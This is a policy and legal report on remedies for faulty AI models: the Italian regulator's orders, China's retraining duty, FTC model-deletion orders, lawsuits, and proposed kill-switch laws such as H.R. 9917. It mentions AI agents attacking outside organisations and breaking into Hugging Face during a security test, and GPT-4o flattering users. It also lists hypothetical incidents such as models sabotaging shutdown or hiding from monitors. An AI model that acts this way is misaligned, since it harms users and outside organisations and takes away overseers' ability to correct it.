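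The order concerned data, but ChatGPT cannot answer people in Italy without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks. By then it had published clearer information about its use of data, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, though the company said it was not yet technically able to correct such errors.

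The Garante therefore obtained real changes to the service, but not to the model. OpenAI did not have to retrain ChatGPT or return it to an earlier version, and ChatGPT still tended to invent facts about people.

The Garante's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek was faster and achieved less. On 28 January 2025, it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante considered this answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

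The immediate effect was that new users in Italy could not easily get the app. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so people could still run copies that sent the company no data. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and accepted conditions, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. An order to leave a market leads to a repair only if the developer wants to return. Luka's case is less clear, because the company changed Replika worldwide at about the time of the Garante's order.

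Data protection law gives individuals a right to complain that the AI Act does not provide for models. Anyone in the EU can complain to an authority about how their own data is handled, and can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint. The fault must involve personal data, so this right might cover a chatbot's false statement that a tenant is a convicted fraudster, but not a wrong legal deadline given to every tenant, because that error doesn't misuse anyone's data.

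### China's duty to retrain

Unlike the European rules, China's rules specify a technical remedy. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, have applied to services for the Chinese public since 15 August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. It must then correct the problem through measures such as "model optimisation training" (further training of the model) and report to the authorities.

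The agency had published a stricter draft in April 2023.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Content that breaks the rules, found in operation or reported by users | Illegal content that the provider discovers |
| Role of further training | To prevent the model from generating such content again | One example of a corrective measure |
| Deadline for that training | Three months | None |
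| Penalties where no other law sets them | Warning, order to correct, suspension or termination of the service, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |

The draft would have made developers responsible for a result that further training cannot guarantee. The final text gives developers more freedom to choose a remedy and officials less to check.

Officials have enforced the measures at least locally. In 2024, the internet regulator of Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, penalised the AI writing site Kaishanhou for generating prohibited information. It warned the company, ordered it to correct its practices and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. The Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of over 960,000 pieces of content in the first phase of a national campaign in 2025. Those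 totals do not show how often a developer had to retrain a model.

The Chinese system has a technical remedy and an authority that can demand it, and users can complain to that authority. But the content the system forbids includes political speech, such as calls to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, so officials can also use the remedy for censorship.

### A recall by software update

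Carmakers already correct products remotely under a regulator's supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but needs an attentive driver. The agency was concerned that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to a recall, and sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver's attention.

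A workshop recall is slower because each owner has to book a repair and each garage needs parts. The largest in the United States covers about 67 million Takata airbags, which can explode and throw metal at occupants. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that owners leave about 25% of recalled vehicles unrepaired in an average year. At that rate, a workshop recall as large as Tesla's would leave about 500,000 cars with the fault. A remote update only requires the car to connect to the network and install the software.

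But completion rates measure how many vehicles received the remedy, not whether it worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Autopilot update after crashes in cars that had already received it, and soon counted 20 such crashes. It also noted that drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because two million cars will have some crashes anyway. To find out whether it worked, the agency would have to compare crashes per mile before and after the update, under similar driving conditions.

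The law behind such recalls matters at least as much as the technology. NHTSA can order a recall after hearing from the manufacturer, which must then provide the remedy free of charge. Any interested person can petition the agency to investigate a suspected defect, though a petitioner cannot force a recall. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses.

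### What carries over to AI models

Remote repair carries over easily to hosted models, although pinned versions and cloud hosts can delay it.

Carmakers can trace owners through a register, but AI models have only a partial equivalent, even when they are hosted. A developer knows which businesses call its model, and a cloud host knows its own customers, but neither usually knows the tenants who read the answers.

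Regulators also have no agreed standard for when a fault in a model counts as a defect. American law requires a recall when a vehicle's defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, which need not be a majority. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and had 50 million conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice in 500 of them. A regulator would have to decide whether to judge the fault by its rate, total or severity, and whether to compare the model with a doctor, another model or no advice at all.

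The other large gap is in incident data. American carmakers must regularly send figures on deaths, injuries and complaints to NHTSA. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while a wrong answer from a model may leave no trace outside a private conversation. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But according to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

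## Court orders, lawsuits and model deletion

American regulators have sometimes gone further than a recall and ordered companies to destroy their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first did so in 2019. Lawyers call the remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the older rule that wrongdoers must give up what they gained. Lee (2025) counts at least ten such orders in the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

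### What companies had to destroy

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used a Facebook app to collect data on more than 50 million people, although the app's users had been promised that it would not collect anything that identified them. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from it. Cambridge Analytica had ten days to do this once the order took effect, and 30 days to confirm under oath that it had. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with.

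| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | False statements about face recognition in a photo app | Photos of people who had left, face data taken without consent, models developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collection of children's data without parental consent | The data and models developed with it |
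| Edmodo, 2023 | Collection of pupils' data without parental consent | The data and models developed with it |
| Ring, 2023 | Access by staff and contractors to customers' private videos | Older recordings, face data and models developed with them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Careless use of face recognition on shoppers | Photos and videos of shoppers, and models derived from them |

These were specialised models, not general-purpose chatbots. A company could still have to delete much more than the unlawful data. According to the FTC, Everalbum had combined millions of faces from its users' photos with faces from public collections to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It had to delete every model developed with users' photos, however much of the other training data was lawful.

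Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies on AI, note that the FTC gave companies 90 days or less to complete the destruction. The FTC relies largely on the company's own account of what it did. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and the FTC promised to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The Cambridge Analytica order also let the FTC copy the company's documents and inspect its computers. Even an inspector cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model on another disk, so the FTC depends heavily on penalties to deter companies from lying or disobeying. In 2021, each violation of a final FTC order could carry a penalty of up to $43,280.

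Courts have barely tested the FTC's authority to order deletion, because nearly all the companies settled. Cambridge Analytica did not settle, but it was defunct and never answered the complaint. Gesser and colleagues point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to recover money from wrongdoers. According to Margot Kaminski's review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling does not prevent deletion orders, because they control a company's future conduct and take no money. No company has yet made a court decide this question.

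### When destruction fits the harm

Lee argues that regulators use one name for two different deletion remedies. The first takes away what a company built with unlawful data. The second responds to what a model does in use, whether or not its training data was lawful, and resembles a product recall.

Deleting a model fits the harm best when one company collected data unlawfully, built the model mainly from that data and still profits from it. It fits less well when the harm came from how somebody used a model. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought face recognition from two suppliers and used it to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her with an image described as a white woman with blonde hair. Rite Aid had to delete the photos it had collected and any models derived from them. But as Lee points out, the model that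 made the false matches may not have been one of those models. The FTC's five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition addressed the harm more directly.

Deletion also treats a model as a single object with one owner, but models are usually part of what Lee calls a supply chain. Suppose one company trains a general model, another fine-tunes it on tenants' records to make the housing model, and a cloud host serves it to housing associations. If the second company obtained the records unlawfully, deleting its fine-tuned version removes what it gained and leaves the general model intact. If the first company had trained the general model on those records, deleting that model could also shut down unrelated software built on it, such as a hospital's. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC made the company tell everyone further along the chain who had received its photos to delete them and any models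 trained on them. Those recipients had not signed the settlement, so Lee thinks it is unclear what would happen if they refused.

Wilf-Townsend objects that deletion can be disproportionate. He calls the FTC's practice a "no bad bytes" rule, because a small amount of unlawful data can lead to the deletion of a whole model. Suppose a general model is worth $1 billion and unlawfully obtained articles contribute $100,000 of that. Deleting the model would destroy 10,000 times what the developer gained from the articles. He wants courts to consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the developer was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a milder remedy would work. Milder remedies include filters, fine-tuning and unlearning (training a model to lose the influence of particular data). Kaminski replies that this test would again require courts to put a value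 on data, which deletion avoids.

Lee wants regulators to have more remedies to choose from, match the remedy to the harm, and consider the remedy's effects on everyone in the supply chain. She cites product recalls, which range from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production with refunds. She accepts destroying a model for egregious offences or very great dangers. For the wrong eviction deadline, her approach would favour making the developer correct the answer rather than destroy a model that otherwise helps tenants.

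### The case for a harsh remedy

Supporters value deletion because it makes the company lose more than it gained. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, says in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?* that large technology companies barely notice fines, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is."

A hypothetical calculation supports her argument. Suppose unlawfully obtained photos add $6 million to the value of a model that would otherwise be worth $24 million, and there is a 25% chance that the FTC acts. If the company would lose only the $6 million it gained, its expected loss is $1.5 million, so breaking the law is profitable. If it would lose the whole $30 million model, its expected loss is $7.5 million, more than it gained. The remedy deters companies partly because it can take more than they gained by breaking the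 law, which Wilf-Townsend considers disproportionate.

Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected the threat of model deletion to also give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that cannot show which data went into which model risks having to delete more models. Those records would help engineers find the cause of later faults.

Deterrence depends on companies expecting the FTC to act. If the chance of FTC action in the example falls from 25% to 10%, the expected loss falls to $3 million and breaking the law becomes profitable again, even though the remedy is just as harsh.

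### How the FTC changed course

The FTC has five seats, and the president nominates its members. In December 2024, its outgoing majority approved an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The order banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service but did not require it to delete a model. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the order.

A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order by two votes to none. Broadband Breakfast reported that he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members at the time. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The two commissioners found in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law.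 Some Rytr users had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anybody had published a false one.

Ferguson had made much the same legal argument in 2024, before the action plan existed, so he did not invent it to suit the new policy. But the law had not changed in the meantime, and the case shows how easily a settlement can be cancelled. Rytr agreed and waived its right to notice, and no judge had to approve. The law firm Parker Poe warns companies in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* that a later administration could reverse the policy again and pursue conduct from earlier years.

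The settlement with the dating site OkCupid in March 2026 was closer to the Everalbum case. According to the FTC, OkCupid had given a third party nearly three million users' photos, with location and other data, despite promising in its privacy policy not to share data this way. The third party was Clarifai, a company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. It had asked for the photos in 2014 to train face recognition. The FTC also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of trying to obstruct the investigation.

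In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and Match agree not to misrepresent how they handle personal data, and to keep records and report to the FTC. The order lasts 20 years. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that the order does not require the compliance programme found in many earlier privacy settlements.

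Clarifai deleted the material without being ordered to. *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that the photos were gone. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted the models trained on them. Trahan said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place", while an FTC spokesman called the issue baseless. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, which may explain why it did not seek an order against the company. The people in the photos got roughly what an order would have given them, but 12 years after the transfer. Clarifai has not told the public how many models it deleted or how long they were in use.

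The FTC still acts against companies that make false claims about AI products. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it also warned developers against secretly designing a model to put other aims ahead of accuracy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). But in the FTC's view, a wrong answer is not necessarily deception, and a clear enough disclosure can prevent a violation. A developer could therefore warn tenants that its housing model makes mistakes and still not correct the wrong eviction deadline.

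### What private lawsuits have obtained

People who cannot persuade the FTC to act can go to court themselves. No American court is publicly known to have ordered a developer, over its objection, to retrain, roll back or destroy a general-purpose model in public use. A regional court in Munich came closest in November 2025, when it found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and prohibited the company from storing the lyrics in its models or reproducing them in answers without a licence. The court let OpenAI choose how to comply, and the company could still appeal.

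The American cases in the table include two brought by parents whose teenage sons died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over GPT-4o.

| Case | Change sought | Obtained by order or settlement | What the company changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Safeguards for minors; deletion of models built with improperly obtained data | Agreement to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms | Crisis notices, a separate model for teenagers, then an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
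| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Age checks, parental controls, firm refusals on suicide methods, independent audits | No injunction known | Parental controls; other models for some sensitive conversations |
| *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, December 2023 | Destruction of models and training data that contain its articles | No order for destruction known | OpenAI said it was working to stop models from repeating articles |
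| *Concord v. Anthropic*, October 2023 | An end to the unlicensed use of song lyrics | Court-approved agreement in January 2025 to keep filters for lyrics on current and future models | Anthropic had already added filters |

Character Technologies announced its first new safeguards on the day Garcia sued, and it barred minors from open-ended chat a year later. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but how much is unclear because legislators and regulators were pressing both companies at the time. The companies also chose which safeguards to offer. The Raines had asked for an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter, which would have told outsiders whether the safeguards worked, but OpenAI's parental controls did not include one. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with no known court order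 requiring it.

In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. That ruling helps later claimants, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it promised nothing. But the case settled before a jury decided whether the app was defective, and nobody outside the case knows whether the settlement requires the company to keep the new safeguards.

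Courts have clearer authority under copyright law to order a model's destruction than the FTC has. A federal statute lets them order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can make unlawful copies. Whether a model is such an article is disputed. The Munich court found that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, but in the same month the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that destruction would probably be disproportionate in the New York Times case.

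Copyright owners may also prefer money. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but lets it keep its models. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, though downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

### Damages and injunctions

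Damages compensate people for harm that has already happened. They affect the developer's decision to correct the AI model by raising s in the incentive model. They do not change the AI model itself, so a developer can pay damages and leave the fault in place.

An injunction is a court's order to do something or stop doing it. It can require a developer to change or withdraw a model, even if paying damages would be cheaper. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine it for every day it fails to comply.

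An injunction is harder to get. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a claimant normally has to show that she will suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the order would not impose an unfair burden on the other side, and that it would not damage the public interest. A developer would point to everyone who benefits from the model. The order must also be specific. Engineers could test whether a model has stopped telling tenants that they have 28 days, but they would not know what to change if the order were to "stop giving bad legal advice".

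The person with the strongest claim for compensation may be unable to get a court to order a change. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages, but the Supreme Court refused him an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. A tenant who has already lost her home could face the same objection in federal court, while one who still relies on the chatbot would have a better case if she knew that its answers were wrong.

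State attorneys general can often avoid this difficulty because they sue on behalf of the public. If a judge granted the Florida attorney general's request for outside safety checks on OpenAI's new models, the order would have to specify who carries out the checks and what counts as passing.

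## Proposed shutdown laws and what they would reach

An attorney general who wants a court to stop a model usually has to rely on laws about unfair business practices or defective products, written before such models existed. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the most capable models, but these mainly require developers to plan for disasters and report safety incidents. In 2026, members of Congress and a California expert group proposed letting a public official order a shutdown.

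### What the enacted laws require

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of models' abilities, uses, risks and incidents.

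A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that an incident has to involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so few faults qualify. Legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

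SB 53 does not let any official order a model offline. The state can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own published framework, so a developer that had promised there to withdraw a model in certain circumstances would have a reason to do so. But each developer decides whether to include such a promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. CalMatters describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as similar to California's, which suggests that officials there also receive plans and reports but cannot stop a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison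 of state and foreign laws by the think tank CSIS, found that most include safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments.

In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws may help outsiders detect a fault and check a repair, but they don't let outsiders decide whether or how to repair it.

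### The shutdown clause that Newsom vetoed

California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut them down, submit to outside audits and answer to a new state Board of Frontier Models. The shutdown requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have written their own rules for when to shut a model down.

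Both houses passed the bill despite fierce opposition from industry, but Newsom vetoed it that September. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". He objected mainly that it covered all large models regardless of risk, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. Such a test would impose strict rules on a large model that sorts customers' emails but none on a small model trained to design toxins. Supporters of the cost threshold could reply that developers know what training will cost before they know what the model can do, so the duties can start early.

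Newsom returned to the idea two years later, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November how California could require a "kill switch".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already proposed a federal version, H.R. 9917, which they introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong.

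The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a developer to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

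Four kinds of event would qualify: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines this last term broadly, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

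The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred. The developer must obey the order while challenging it. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The developer also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, but its customers have no right to do so.

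After an order, the developer must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review, and report to Congress. These duties provide an outside check and preserve the evidence, both of which many corrections fail to do.

Some of the bill's definitions would be open to dispute. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so that developers can safely provoke bad behaviour in a controlled environment. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The Secretary could argue that the attack stopped being a test once the agents left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could argue that it was still a test.

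The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from "such technology", meaning AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. If the phrase refers to one particular system, a new model would not be covered at first because it earned nothing the year before. It would be covered if the phrase refers to all of a company's large systems together. The Secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

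In August 2026, Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's new plan and other federal bills

California published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026, with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum safety standards and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It should also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

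The shutdown power is meant for a company that refuses to contain a dangerous system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The table compares this plan with H.R. 9917.

| | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, that the company cannot or will not contain |
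| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State authorities |
| Evidence required | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard of proof | A catastrophic threat that is imminent |
| Challenge | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit; the order stays in force meanwhile | Courts; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
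| Preparation | Ability to stop the system and cut off users | Shutdown plans made with cloud hosts, which independent experts test regularly |

Several details of the Californian plan come from Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, which adds that a complete shutdown should be a last resort.

The plan addresses who supplies the evidence more fully than the federal bill does. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them. The plan therefore suggests that state officials assign auditors to companies. It would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers.

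From 7 December, California legislators could introduce bills based on the plan. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law."

In late November, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a broader bill on advanced AI in Congress. Lau and colleagues describe changes that would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, but none that would create a shutdown power. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

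The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would get test results before the public could use a model, but a poor result would not by itself block its release, because the ban depends on whether the developer takes part. The business group Leadership Now Project wants Congress to give the government explicit authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

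### How large the penalties would be

H.R. 9917 sets a maximum penalty of $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. How severe these penalties are depends on the developer's revenue, which is uncertain for OpenAI. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and near $70 billion in late September. The higher figure comes from unnamed sources quoted by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Annual recurring revenue projects a company's current sales over a year, so it can exceed what a growing company has actually earned.

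The table divides each annual figure by 365. It also includes a company at the bill's minimum revenue.

| | Minimum covered company | OpenAI, lower figure | OpenAI, higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $40 billion | $70 billion |
| Daily revenue | $1.4 million | $110 million | $192 million |
| $2 million penalty as a share of daily revenue | 146% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| $20 million penalty as a share of daily revenue | 1,460% | 18% | 10% |

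The maximum penalty would quickly ruin the smallest covered company but would take only about 10% of OpenAI's revenue at the higher revenue figure, or about 18% at the lower one. If shutting down a model cost OpenAI a larger share of its revenue than that, it would lose less by paying the penalty.

These thresholds are too low if a shutdown also saves money or customers switch to the company's other models. If savings and switching offset half the lost revenue, the thresholds would double to about 21% and 36%. A defiant company would also face more than the penalty, because the bill lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for further relief, and a company that disobeyed a judge would be in contempt. A penalty set as a share of turnover, as in the EU, would rise as a developer grew.

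SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is much smaller. OpenAI would take in that much in 8 to 13 minutes, depending on which revenue figure is right.

### Would the laws have covered GPT-4o's flattery?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful test of these laws and proposals because the fault was widespread and undramatic, although none of them existed in its current form at the time.

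| Law or proposal | Threshold met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | Almost certainly not | Nobody has linked the update to a catastrophic event |
| H.R. 9917, shutdown order | Arguable | The model may have pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend |
| California's recommendations, shutdown order | No | They cover only catastrophic risks, and OpenAI acted without an order |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan was rewriting it | No shutdown to trigger | The reported changes concern reports, audits and disclosure |
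| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | The ban depends on taking part in tests, whatever they find |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | By its title, this bill concerns AI far more capable than people |

Whether H.R. 9917 would cover GPT-4o's flattery depends on the meaning of "goal". The Secretary could argue that GPT-4o had learned to pursue users' approval at the expense of honesty, contrary to OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI could reply that a habit of flattery is not a goal. It could also point to the bill's examples of lost control, such as a system that disables its monitoring or obtains its own weights. Those examples suggest that the sponsors meant something more serious, but the bill does not limit the definition to them.

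If the broad reading is right, many ordinary faults would count as a loss of control. For example, a model that writes needlessly long answers because training rewarded length would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary would have to respond in proportion, but would have a legal basis for intervening in almost any behaviour a developer had not planned.

The bill's reporting deadline would also have come too late for this fault. If OpenAI recognised a covered incident on 27 April, its report would have been due on 12 May, two weeks after the rollback began. The order could have helped only if OpenAI had refused to restore the older version. Even that version was flattering, and the bill gives the Secretary no test for how much flattery is acceptable.

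None of these proposals would help the legal-aid worker in the housing case. Hundreds of families can lose their homes because of a wrong eviction deadline without it causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that makes a specialised housing model probably also falls far below the thresholds for computing costs and revenue.

### Objections to a shutdown power

Officials could use a power over AI models against their opponents. H.R. 9917 would give them an unusually precise power, because developers would have to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the terms of service. An emergency order after a covered incident could include such suspensions, and an administration might use the incident as an excuse to suspend a hostile newspaper's account.

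The bill's supporters can answer that Commerce has already taken Fable 5 offline under an export law with no provisions on AI incidents. The bill would restrain officials more than that law does, through written triggers, a report to Congress and access to a court. It would also have made the Fable 5 order hard to justify, because a weakness that researchers have found is not yet an incident. But its broad definition of lost control undermines these restraints, and the bill exempts what developers submit from freedom-of-information laws. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly criticizes Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, arguing that decisions inside an intelligence agency are hard to contest. Congress could narrow the definition and require the Secretary to publish reasons, with dangerous technical details removed.

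Shutdown orders may also restrict speech. People use chatbots to write and to find information, and American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. An order that stops a model from breaking into computers is easier to defend than one prompted by the political content of its answers. An order to make GPT-4o less flattering would fall between the two, because it would regulate the tone a company's product uses with adults. Shutdown laws that extend to everyday faults will therefore face stronger constitutional objections than those limited to cyberattacks.

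A mistaken shutdown order could itself cause serious harm. If the Secretary misread the evidence and shut down a model worth $20 million a day to its users, and the mistake took five days to correct, users would lose $100 million. That equals the economic damage H.R. 9917 requires for a covered incident. Milder measures would reduce the loss, and the bill tells the Secretary to consider a graduated system that includes slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or "an earlier version". If an earlier version kept 90% of the model's value, the same five-day mistake would cost users $10 million.

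Opponents of strict laws also warn that developers will move away. A law that depends on where a company offers its services would still apply if the company moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas or abroad, and H.R. 9917 does not limit its coverage to American companies. A developer would have to give up its American customers to escape the law. A developer with no American customers or property could ignore the penalties, as DeepSeek tried to do with Italy's data protection authority.

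According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable a model already running on other companies' servers. Shutdown plans can include cloud hosts, and under H.R. 9917 a host that earns enough from a model could receive its own order. Neither measure reaches downloaded open weights. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, and Lieu spoke specifically of closed-weight models when he called for its passage. A shutdown law therefore works best for the most capable hosted models, during the months before open-weight models catch up.

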